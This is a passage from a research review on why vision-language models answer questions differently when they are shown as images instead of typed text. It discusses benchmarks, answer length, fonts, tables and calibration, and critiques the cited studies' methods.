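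Even when the model can read the text, the difference may be an artefact of how the test limits and scores answers. REST capped most answers at 1,024 tokens and marked any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. If a model writes at a different length or ignores the requested format when the question is an image, its accuracy will change even though its knowledge has not.

The check also changes which questions are counted. Van Sprang and colleagues left out long questions and those with LaTeX code from the start, and the filter then removes any question the model misreads. Each model is therefore graded on a slightly different set, probably a somewhat easier one. The effect is much larger for a model that reads 57% of the pictures than for one that reads 98%, where it hardly matters.

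Researchers sometimes conclude too much from correct transcripts. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) gave several models the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 as images of black text on white. They report that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong from the image, and they treat this as evidence that poor perception is not the main cause of its errors. But the model correctly transcribed 97% of all the problems, so most of its errors would have been on correctly transcribed problems whatever the cause.

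It is more informative to ask how many errors the picture added. The model got about 24.5% of the typed problems wrong. If that rate applied equally to problems it could and couldn't transcribe, the expected numbers of errors would be as follows:

| | Problems | Errors expected from typed rate | Errors with pictures | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 484 | 118 | 133 | 15 |
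| Transcribed wrongly | 16 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

On this rough calculation, about two thirds of the extra errors were on problems that the model could read. Misread problems are probably harder in typed form as well. If so, misreading explains an even smaller share of the extra errors. Lau and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks right, but the 92% figure makes the case seem stronger than it is. They also found that the models they checked recovered most of the lost accuracy when working from their own transcripts.

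Lau and colleagues supply some of the most recent results as well, published in November 2026. They added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested three newer models on all the problems, whether or not the models could transcribe them:

| Model | MATH-500, typed | MATH-500, picture | GPQA, typed | GPQA, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
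| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |

The gap averages 7.5 points on GPQA, the harder test, and 2.5 points on MATH-500. The difference is partly because MATH-500 scores are close to 100%. The proportional increase in errors is larger on MATH-500, where Qwen3.6-27B makes almost twice as many errors when the problems are pictures, compared with only about a third more on GPQA. The gap had not disappeared on either test in these models, though none of them is among the strongest available in late 2026.

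### When the picture is harder to read or recognise

REST makes the text as easy to read as possible. Liu and colleagues instead varied how hard it was to read, and kept the items that a model misread. Their VISTA-Bench has 1,500 items from four existing tests. Of these, 500 contain only a question. The other 1,000 also include a figure, which the model receives as a separate picture whether the question is given as text or as an image, so only the question changes form.

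Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 1.6 points, from 81.9% to 80.3%, when the questions were shown as images, while GPT-5.2's fell 11.7 points, from 69.5% to 57.8%. Larger models don't always lose less. InternVL3.5-241B lost 13.7 points and Qwen3.5-122B lost 4.1, while the much smaller MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3. Multiple-choice options may also hide some of the loss, because a model that misreads part of a question can still recognise a plausible answer. On the 38 open-ended questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 28 right as text and 19 as images, though that is a very small sample.

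Many of the pictures are deliberately hard to read, so these figures are not directly comparable with REST's. More than a third of the questions are in 9-point type, which makes letters less than ten pixels high at the chosen resolution. Nearly a third are in a handwriting font, and 57% have one or both of these features. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's gap was 3.1 points overall, 7.7 with the small type, 9.2 with the handwriting font, and almost zero with large type or standard fonts.

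Liu and colleagues argue that models with better reading skills have smaller gaps, but they directly compare only two models. Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher than InternVL3.5-8B on two tests of reading documents and text in images, and its gap on VISTA-Bench is smaller (6.7 points versus 9.1). The two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

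A second experiment makes the argument more convincing. Liu and colleagues used separate text-recognition software to convert the pictures to typed text, then gave that text to the same two models. With the best software, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap fell to 3.1 points and InternVL3.5-8B's to 2.4. Difficulty reading the pictures therefore accounts for at least half of each model's gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the rest to something other than recognition, such as lost layout. That could be right, but the software may also have made mistakes.

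VISTA-Bench also provides some evidence about the artefact account. Items with a figure have an attachment in both modes, so they should show no gap if the presence of an attachment were what lowered accuracy. Across 18 models, the average gap was 10.5 points on these items and 15.2 on items without a figure. An attachment by itself can't explain the 10.5-point gap. It might contribute to the 4.7-point difference between the two groups, although Liu and colleagues suggest that the figure helps the model work out what the question is about.

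A picture can also be difficult because it shows an object instead of a word, as in Hua and colleagues' TokenSwap test, published in July 2026, which has 1,516 questions with about 4.6 pictures each. Accuracy fell by between 4.2 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 47.4 points (InternVL2-8B). Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

Nine of the models also saw pictures of the *words*, which brings this test closer to REST. The table gives their accuracy for four of the nine:

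| Model | Typed words | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

For the strongest models, reading a few words from pictures lowers the score by less than a point, and almost all the loss comes from recognising objects. LLaVA-OneVision-7B loses nearly everything as soon as the words appear in pictures instead of typed text. So the same overall gap could have different causes in different models. Adding white images has a negligible effect, which is also evidence against input length as an explanation.

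Hua and colleagues also compared eight models' results on their own test and on SEAM, the benchmark of chess, chemistry, music and graph problems. Models that were more accurate on one tended to be more accurate on the other, but the sizes of their modality gaps on the two tests were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03). Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but it would still be unwise to treat the modality gap as a single property of a model that any matched test can measure.

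Their training experiments provide evidence about the text-bound account, but only for accuracy. Extra training on typed conversations widened Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy gap between the modes from 23.2 to 26.8 points. Training it instead on the same conversations with some words replaced by pictures narrowed the gap to 16.7.

### Similar internal representations

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. They took 1,000 photographs of objects, each with a short label, and presented every label as typed text and as a picture of the text. For each version, they averaged the vectors that the model computes for its tokens. They then measured how often a picture's average vector was closest in direction to that of the correct typed label. Models that matched pictures to labels correctly more often also had higher agreement on REST.

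The correlation is hard to interpret because it is across models. More or better training might lead a model to represent pictures and words more similarly and also to answer more questions correctly, and a model that answers more questions correctly will usually give the same answer to both versions of a question more often. The similarity could then be a by-product of good training and do nothing to make the answers consistent. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the causal question open and propose settling it by training a model to make its representations more similar, then checking whether its answers agree more often.

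Another experiment shows why this caution is needed. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three models the same items as sound and as images. They found directions in the models' internal states that predicted whether the two answers would differ, but shifting the states along those directions had as little effect on the answers as shifting them in random directions. Shifting them along a different set of directions, which encode the answer itself, did change the answers, and doing this for only one modality produced disagreement.

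It is not very surprising that changing the part of the state that encodes the answer changes the answer. The useful result is that something inside the model can predict disagreement quite well without causing it. Cho and Park compared sound with images and did not test van Sprang and colleagues' similarity measure, so that measure could still reflect a cause.

### How much of the disagreement is ordinary variation?

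A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, reports five runs of OpenAI's o3 on the same image items. o3's accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 40.2% in one category, but only from 91.4% to 93.2% in another. Someone comparing one text run with one image run could easily mistake variation of this size for an effect of modality.

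Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the average accuracy gaps that Lau and colleagues found. They ran each condition three times, and for the three newer models the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.8 points, while the gaps were between 2.1 and 10.1 points.

Disagreement on individual questions is harder to interpret. InternVL3-14B scored 82.9% on typed MMLU questions and 83.0% on pictures of them, yet it got 17.8% of the questions it could solve wrong in at least one format. Switching from text to pictures must have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Some questions might be easier as pictures and others as text, or the model might be unsure about many of them, so that any small change can alter its answer.

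A little unreliability is enough to produce a failure rate like GPT-5-mini's. Suppose a model gets each question it can solve right 97% of the time, whatever the form. The chance that it is right three times in a row is

$$0.97^3 \approx 0.913$$

so it would fail at least once on about 8.7% of the questions, which happens to be GPT-5-mini's score. The same thing would happen if all three forms were typed. The calculation doesn't show that GPT-5-mini's inconsistency is just noise, but the score alone can't rule that out.

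Van Sprang and colleagues reduced randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token, wherever they could (GPT-5-mini does not offer that setting). They report no baseline for how often a model disagrees with itself when every version of a question is typed. Hua and colleagues' white-image test comes fairly close to measuring this, but they report average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

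A fairer baseline would use three typed versions of each question, with small changes to the instructions, and calculate the CFR in the same way. The instructions need to vary because they also differ slightly between the forms in REST. For the equations, for example, the picture and mixed versions mention an image and the typed version does not. Repeating the same typed question would not be sufficient, because at temperature zero the model should give nearly the same answer every time. If GPT-5-mini still failed in at least one typed version on 6% of the questions it could solve, only about 3 of its 8.7 points could be attributed to the picture.

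## How rendering, tables and answer length change the size of the gap

The size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on how researchers draw the question, word the instructions and score the reply. Qwen3-VL-8B loses 63 points on grade-school arithmetic in one test and 5 points on much harder mathematics in another. Sun and colleagues offer the widest comparison of such choices. They gave seven models seven sets of questions. Five of the sets are ordinary text that the team drew as pictures, and the other two use pictures of real documents. Each model met the questions in up to five forms:

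- typed text alone;
- a picture alone, with the instructions drawn into it;
- a picture of the question with typed instructions;
- one pass, in which the model transcribes the picture and solves the problem in the same reply;
- two passes, with the transcript and the answer in separate queries.

The results vary most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

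| Model | Typed | Picture alone | Picture, typed instructions | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
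| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B solves about 94 of every 100 problems when they are typed and only 31 when they are shown as pictures. When it works from its own transcripts of them, it solves 95, so it can extract what it needs from the pictures. Misreading is therefore not the main cause of the 63-point loss. The result excludes little else, because all three accounts predict that the gap closes once the question is typed again.

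Sun and colleagues report drops above 60 points for several models. Only Qwen3-VL-8B drops that much when given the picture alone. InternVL3-8B loses 35 points, and the other five lose almost nothing or improve.

Some of the other numbers probably have little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 95% when the instructions are inside the picture and under 5% when they are typed beside it. Pixtral-12B gets 4% of the original typed problems right but 55% of its own typed transcripts, although the two queries should be nearly identical. On the multiple-choice test ARC, two models score exactly zero in the one-pass condition, although guessing would give about 25%. Most likely, the models replied in a form the scoring program could not use, or small differences in the prompt changed how they answered.

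Lau and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the two-pass test on the competition problems in MATH-500, using the same instruction in every condition. Four small models averaged 58.8% on typed problems, 51.6% on pictures and 59.7% on their own transcripts of the pictures, so transcribing first removed the entire average loss of 7 points. They also tried telling the model to describe the image in detail and then solve the problem in the same reply. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 12 points and changed the other three models' scores by less than a point. A one-pass prompt therefore doesn't always do serious harm, but it can't replace a separate transcript.

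### Shorter answers to pictures

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to models answering too briefly when the question is a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters per reply to typed questions and 32 to pictures, a ratio of 19. Pixtral-12B averaged 115 and 23, a ratio of 5. The paper reports that replies to pictures are 5 to 19 times shorter, but it gives average lengths only for these two models, so the range may not hold for the other five.

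In one of their examples, a hiker on a 12-mile trail covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and the model must find how fast she has to walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. In text mode, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole walk must take 3 hours, which leaves 1 hour for the last 6 miles, and correctly answered 6. In image mode, it gave no working and answered 12.

Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 wrong answers to find out what kinds of mistake the pictures caused. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which the categories come from the data, not a prior hypothesis. GPT-5.2 read 1,000 errors and proposed 415 short labels. It then sorted further errors into those labels, with a human reviewing every change, until 50 errors in a row needed no new label. A human expert then grouped the labels into a few broad categories. Calculation mistakes made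 up 11.1% of errors in text mode and 16.7% in image mode, and formatting mistakes rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The team concludes that pictures leave a model's knowledge and logic intact and only suppress its step-by-step working.

The conclusion is plausible, but the error counts are weak support for it. They are shares of errors, not rates per question. Qwen3-VL-8B got 6 of every 100 typed GSM8K problems wrong and 69 of every 100 pictures. If reasoning mistakes were 30% of its errors in both modes, they would rise from about 2 to about 21 per 100 questions, which is hardly "unchanged". There is also a problem with classifying a reply that consists of one wrong number. Nobody can tell from "12" whether the model set the problem up wrongly or slipped in the arithmetic, and the instructions for sorting errors assigned anything involving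 numbers to the calculation category. So some of the rise in calculation mistakes may be a side effect of the missing working. In addition, the sorters had most trouble with the boundary between factual and reasoning errors, which is the boundary the claim relies on. (Human and GPT-5.2 labels agreed on 75% of a sample of 50.)

Comparing the prompts is a better test. The GSM8K prompt tells the model to put only the final answer between two tags and never asks for working, so a model could easily take it as a request for a bare answer. Lau and colleagues explicitly asked for step-by-step reasoning with both text and pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B then scored only 4.7 points lower on pictures, falling from 75.5% to 70.9%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems and pictures, but it suggests that a clear request for working removes most of this model's loss, though not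 all of it. Lau and colleagues report that the remaining loss is not due to the length of the replies.

Models also seem to give short answers when the question is typed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 64% of the typed MATH-500 problems when asked for steps, but only 19% of the much easier typed GSM8K problems when not asked. If a prompt fails to get this model to show its working, accuracy falls about equally on text and images, and the gap appears to be zero.

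### Is it the length or the words?

A longer reply could help because it gives the model more computation, because it contains reasoning, or because it turns the picture's content into text. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, separates these possibilities, using questions whose answers appear in a short passage. Each model answered from the typed passage, from a picture of the passage, and from its own transcript of the picture. Shi counts a passage as recognised if the correct answer appears word for word in a second, separate transcript, and defines the gap on recognised passages only:

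$$G = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{transcript}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{image}}$$

With letters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 84% of the passages. On those passages, it answered 66.4% of questions correctly from its transcript and 55.7% from the picture, a gap of 10.7 points. All six models that answer without an extended reasoning phase had gaps of 7 to 14 points. Larger size did not reduce the gap, which was 11.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 14.0 for the 32-billion one. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none, on a subset of 90 questions.

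Nearly all the models with small gaps write out their reasoning before answering. Shi tested whether this keeps the gap small by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. The gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 6.0 to 13.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Giving the models their own transcripts of the passage instead, written before they had seen the question, recovered 71% and 65% of the lost benefit. Two controls show that extra length alone isn't enough. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a transcript of the right passage beat a string of 200 dots by 6.1 points and a transcript from another question by 12.2.

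So on these questions the model mainly needs to have the relevant words in its own text, and the reasoning itself adds less. Shi also cut the models' reasoning into fragments. Fragments that still stated the answer recovered most of the benefit, while those with every mention of it removed recovered none. Arithmetic is different because the answer to the hiking problem isn't written anywhere in the picture, so the model has to derive it. The short replies on GSM8K therefore probably left out both the relevant words and the reasoning steps the model needed.

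The first of these losses may occur because the model draws on the picture before it has turned the letters into words, a step that typed text doesn't need. Shi blocked the connection between the picture and the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B one layer at a time, and found that the answer draws on the picture mostly in layers 14 to 30 of 36. But the vectors for the picture only start to resemble those for written words at layer 24. Shi estimates that 81% of what the answer takes from the picture is taken before that point.

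### Training a model to show its working

If a model can already solve a problem as text, its own text solutions can be used to train it to solve the same problem as an image. Sun and colleagues call this self-distillation. They ran each model on the text versions of about 7,000 training questions, kept the replies with the right answer, and paired each reply with an image of its question. They then fine-tuned the language model on these pairs for two or three hours on a single GPU, without changing the image encoder.

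| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Picture, before | Picture, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 30.7% | 92.7% | 62.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 71.0% | 72.7% | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 71.0% | 71.7% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 33.9% | 68.0% | 25.9 | 7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 33.9% | 72.5% | 25.9 | 1.5 |

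The arithmetic result is impressive, and 62 points is far more than better reading could produce. But a gap can also shrink because the typed score falls. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on MMLU, its score on image versions of MMLU questions rose by less than a point while the gap fell by seven points, so its typed score must have dropped from 78.4% to about 72%. Sun and colleagues state that typed performance held up or improved in every case, which doesn't fit these numbers.

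InternVL3-8B shows the opposite pattern. After training on arithmetic pictures, its typed MMLU score rose from 59.8% to 75.2%. Grade-school arithmetic is unlikely to have taught it that much law and biology. More probably, its answers to typed questions had also been too short or in the wrong format, and the training fixed this for both typed and image questions.

Which part of the model is changed matters less than one might expect. Retraining only the image encoder still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's picture score on GSM8K to 85.3%. Lau and colleagues, using a different training method, took a trained Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of pictures of MATH-500 problems and inserted them into the untrained model. The untrained model's accuracy on those pictures rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost its score on the typed problems. The language model itself stayed the same in both experiments. It could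 already work through the problems, and changing the signal it received from the picture was enough to make it do so. The text-bound account makes the same claim about dispositions such as honesty or refusal, although the behaviour tested here is working through a problem.

Lau and colleagues also found some evidence that this kind of training may have side effects. One of their methods closely resembles self-distillation but uses only problems that the model solved as text and failed as pictures. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictures of MATH-500 problems by 6.2 points, but lowered its scores on two tests with real diagrams by 2.7 and 6.5 points. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training strengthens the successful ones, raised the score on the same pictures by 11.5 points without such losses.

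A control applied the same reinforcement learning to typed versions of the same problems. This is similar to the text-only training test described earlier, but for a skill rather than a disposition. After typed training, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 8.4 points on pictures, nearly three quarters of its gain from training on pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by only 0.2 points, compared with 6.5 from training on pictures. If the transfer of a skill differs this much between two models from one developer, there is little reason to expect dispositions to transfer equally well in every model.

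### Fonts and resolution

Studies differ on whether the font matters. Sun and colleagues drew their questions in a default font, inverted colours, a monospaced font and imitation handwriting, and found that the choice could shift accuracy by up to 47 points. The REST study found that font did not affect the consistency of answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one study measured accuracy and the other measured consistency.

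That can't be the whole explanation, because a large change in accuracy forces a change in consistency. Every question that a model gets right in one form and wrong in another is a disagreement, so

$$\text{agreement} \le 1 - |a_1 - a_2|$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies in the two forms. If a model scores 90% with one font and 43% with another, its answers can agree on at most 53% of the questions. REST would have registered a swing like that unless agreement was already very low.

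Two other differences, the choice of font and REST's reading check, look more important. The largest losses come from the handwriting font, much as in VISTA-Bench, while inverted colours and monospaced type did little harm. REST's check would remove many of the questions that an ornate font had made illegible. If these differences explain the results, there is little dispute, since ordinary fonts would make little difference and handwriting would hurt mostly because models misread it. Applying the same check to the handwritten questions would test this directly.

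The same reasoning helps explain why GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points on MMLU when Sun and colleagues showed it the questions as pictures (92.3% to 90.9%), but 11.7 points on VISTA-Bench. VISTA-Bench has harder questions, and a model that starts at 92% has fewer uncertain answers to lose. But errors also grew faster on VISTA-Bench, by 38% compared with 18% on MMLU. The most obvious difference is in the pictures. Sun and colleagues used black text on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels, while many of VISTA-Bench's pictures are deliberately hard to read. GPT-5.2's scores for each font would show whether this explains the larger drop.

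Layout can matter even when the type is plain. When Lau and colleagues rendered the MATH-500 problems as square images, the average accuracy loss grew from 7.2 to 10.8 points. The models also made more transcription errors, but these explain little of the loss, because accuracy on the models' own transcripts of the square images was only 1.2 points lower than on the typed problems.

Models need a minimum resolution to read text in an image, and a higher one to use it to answer questions. Sun and colleagues found that most models kept their accuracy on ARC when the image shrank to half its size, but lost it quickly below that. Shi tested reading and use separately by drawing passages in letters 6 pixels tall and then enlarging the images, which adds no information but gives the model more visual tokens per letter. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the typed passage, it recognised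 49% of the evidence when the letters were enlarged to 9 pixels and 86% at 15 pixels, after which recognition levelled off. Its accuracy in answering from the image was 64% at 15 pixels and rose to 81% at 24.

A picture with 15-pixel letters passes a reading check but still makes the question harder to answer. The type in matched pairs should therefore be well above the smallest size the model can transcribe. Even that may not be enough for every model, since Qwen3-VL-32B still had a gap of 5.8 points at 24 pixels.

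### Pages from real documents

Sun and colleagues report that models handle images of real pages better than synthetic images, such as a single arithmetic problem on a white canvas. On QASPER, where the model answers questions about a whole scientific paper, all five models they compared scored 10 to 34 points higher with images of the PDF pages than with typed text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between real pages and the models' training data. Models see many scanned papers and web pages in training, but few synthetic images of this kind.

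Their fuller results make that explanation doubtful. For some models they also drew the paper's text as plain pictures, and these did about as well as the real pages:

| Model | Typed paper | Real PDF pages | Plain rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.2% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1% | 55.3% | 63.0% |

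If plain renderings gain 15 to 31 points over the typed paper, a realistic appearance can't explain the gain. Something may have gone wrong with the typed version, for example in how the models handled a very long prompt. It is also unclear which questions the team used. The study's main text says the team removed questions that depend on figures and tables, but the appendix labels several of the same scores as results on questions that do depend on them. If the appendix is right, the typed papers may have lacked some of the answers.

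In the Wikipedia test, by contrast, most models did worse with screenshots than with typed passages. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 71.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95% to 85.5%. But the test had only 100 questions, and the screenshots don't always contain the same words as the typed passages. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, about the name of a colonial war, the web page has evidently been rewritten since somebody copied the passage, so the two versions are not a matched pair by this report's standards.

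Shi provides firmer evidence that models can answer as well from real pages as from text. On pages from long documents at their native resolution of 144 dots per inch, Qwen3-VL-8B did as well with the page as with its own transcript. At 48 dots per inch, it did 25.8 points better with the transcript on questions about the text. Where the evidence was purely pictorial, transcribing lowered the score by 8.3 points. A clean page at a normal size may therefore produce little or no gap, but it's too early to say that pages are better than typed text.

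### Tables

Tables are harder to match across text and image because a typed table needs some notation to mark its rows and columns. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) writes the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, and renders each version as an image. It puts 700 questions about 629 tables to ordinary language models as well as vision-language models, a comparison the studies above lack. A vision-language model might do worse than a language model because it sees an image, or because training on images has changed how it handles text.

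The closest pair in the set is Qwen3-30B and its relative Qwen3-VL-30B:

| Notation | Language model, typed | Vision-language model, typed | Vision-language model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 51.1% | 45.3% | 41.1% |
| LaTeX | 48.4% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Markdown | 46.6% | 39.7% | 41.4% |
| Average | 48.7% | 42.9% | 41.6% |

On average, the vision-language model scores 5.9 points lower than the language model when both get the same tables as text, and it loses only 1.3 more points when the tables are given as images. A researcher who compared the language model on text with the vision-language model on images would find a gap of about 7 points and wrongly attribute all of it to the images.

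These figures come from strict scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer. Ahsan and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-30B scores substantially higher under looser matching, especially on typed tables. Using an image instead of text therefore probably lowers the score by more than 1.3 points, and turning the language model into a vision-language model probably lowers it by less than 5.9. The two models also differ in their post-training, so "vision training" here covers everything the developers did differently.

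The choice of text format matters about as much as the choice between text and image. On the same tables and questions, Qwen3-VL-30B scores 4 points lower with images than with HTML, but nearly 2 points higher with images than with Markdown. As with the chess notations in IsoBench, whether a model does better with text or images can depend on the text format.

Some other models do better with text and some with images. With HTML, Gemma 3 12B scores 50.3% on text tables and 38.9% on images, while Ministral 3 14B scores 40.0% and 44.4%. Six of the 13 vision-language models do better with images, though three of these are old or very small. Gemini 3 Flash is the best model in the set, and its text and image scores are within half a point of each other.

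GPT-5.2 loses only 2 to 3 points, even though it gets more than 40% of the questions wrong. Since these are hard questions in clean type, this supports the view that poor rendering, rather than difficult content, caused its larger loss on VISTA-Bench. However, Ahsan and colleagues made half of the set easy and half hard, and sorted the questions by whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could answer them from pictures, so the gaps for those two models are the least trustworthy.

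Misreading explains little of the difficulty with tables. When Ahsan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B to rebuild a pictured table in HTML, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for cell content, but it correctly answered only 41% of the questions about the same kind of picture. Most of those questions were also hard for the model when presented as text, and multi-item look-ups and sums were hard for models generally.

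Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.05 for rebuilding tables in HTML and 0.94 in Markdown, from the same pictures. The low HTML score was an artefact, because the model had read the tables well but the software could parse only 6% of its HTML. Instructions had similarly large effects. In one task, models had to name the first cell of a pictured table, and telling them that the header row doesn't count raised GPT-5.2's score by 84 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 95. The effects of output format and instructions are both larger than the 63 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost when GSM8K problems were shown as pictures, so the text and image versions of a question need identical instructions and a scorer that tolerates differences in formatting.

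### Answer length in tests of dispositions

Hardly any of this evidence concerns honesty or firmness, but the finding about short answers matters for both. A model that works through a typed question may produce reasons for doubt. If it answers the screenshot in one word, it skips that reasoning and may state the same 90% confidence in a worse answer. It may also have less to support its answer when a user objects, since its first reply contains no reasons.

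Suppose that a model gives up 10% of the correct answers that it has worked out in full and 30% of those that it has given in a word, and that these rates are the same for text and pictures. In text mode it works out 80% of its answers, and in image mode only 20%:

| | Worked out | One word | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mode | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% |
| Image mode | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26% |

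The flip rate nearly doubles, even though the model is equally firm with images and text when the answer style is the same. A researcher who recorded only the flips would probably report that firmness doesn't carry over to images.

A study should at least report the length of the replies in each mode. Sorting the answers by length afterwards is better than nothing, but it can mislead because a model may write more when a question is hard. Controlling length in advance is safer, by asking for step-by-step working in both modes or for a bare answer in both. Equal length isn't quite enough, since Shi's strings of dots were long but helped less than a transcript. It is therefore also worth checking whether the reply to the picture restates the question and the evidence.

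Fixing the answer length hides careless short answers to pictures, which also affect ordinary users. A study can run each pair twice, once in the model's natural style and once with the style held fixed. The first run measures the behaviour users see, and the second measures how much of it remains when short answers can't explain it.

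## Calibration: does confidence get worse, or only accuracy?

Vision-language models usually have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) when a question is presented as an image instead of text. Nearly all of the increase seems to come from lower accuracy, since the models state about the same confidence in both formats but get more answers wrong on images. This fits the difficulty account, but it is weaker evidence against the text-bound account than it looks. Most of the models tested barely lower their confidence when typed questions get harder, so they have little of this behaviour to lose when the question is an image.

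### Stated confidence on typed and pictured questions

The main evidence comes from Xuan and colleagues, who asked 14 models to reason step by step and finish with a confidence score between 0% and 100%. One of their tests used IsoBench's text and picture versions of the same questions. These are the overall results for seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, picture | ECE, text | ECE, picture |
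|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.2% | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| o1 | 87.2% | 69.0% | 0.109 | 0.265 |
| o4-mini | 88.8% | 78.1% | 0.058 | 0.110 |
| o3 | 89.7% | 79.5% | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.200 | 0.431 |
| InternVL3-78B | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0.198 | 0.412 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.2% | 49.2% | 0.470 | 0.389 |

ECE was higher with images for 12 of the 14 models. Xuan and colleagues conclude that most models are less well calibrated when they reason over images than over text with the same content. They make an exception for o3 and o4-mini, which have smaller gaps and were trained by OpenAI to use images as part of their reasoning.

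o3 and Qwen2-VL-7B are the only two models whose calibration improved with pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B's improvement is easy to explain, because it also got more answers right with pictures. o3 got fewer right, yet its ECE fell by more than half.

### Why ECE rises when accuracy falls

ECE can never be smaller than the distance between a model's average confidence and its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\,\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc}\,\bigr|$$

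Expected calibration error (ECE) equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy when the model errs in the same direction in every confidence bin, for example when it is overconfident throughout. A model that reports 95% confidence on every question has an ECE of 0.01 if it gets 94% of the typed questions right, and 0.35 if it gets 60% of the image versions right.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes close to this on IsoBench's mathematics questions. With pictures it was right 60.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.353. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 60.3 + 35.3 = 95.6%. This is an inference from the two published numbers, not a figure that Xuan and colleagues report. The same sum gives rough values for the model's other results:

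| Questions | Form | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text | 99.1% | 0.008 | 98.3–99.9% |
| Mathematics | Picture | 60.3% | 0.353 | 95.6% |
| Graphs | Text | 66.8% | 0.320 | 98.8% |
| Graphs | Picture | 61.2% | 0.376 | 98.8% |
| Chess | Text | 41.1% | 0.534 | 94.5% |
| Chess | Picture | 24.1% | 0.724 | 96.5% |

The model seems to state a confidence between 94% and 100% whatever the subject, for both text and images. It looks very well calibrated on typed mathematics only because it is almost always right there. On typed graph problems it is right about two thirds of the time, and its ECE is 0.320, not far below the 0.353 for pictured mathematics. So the model is about as overconfident with text as with pictures when the text problems are hard enough.

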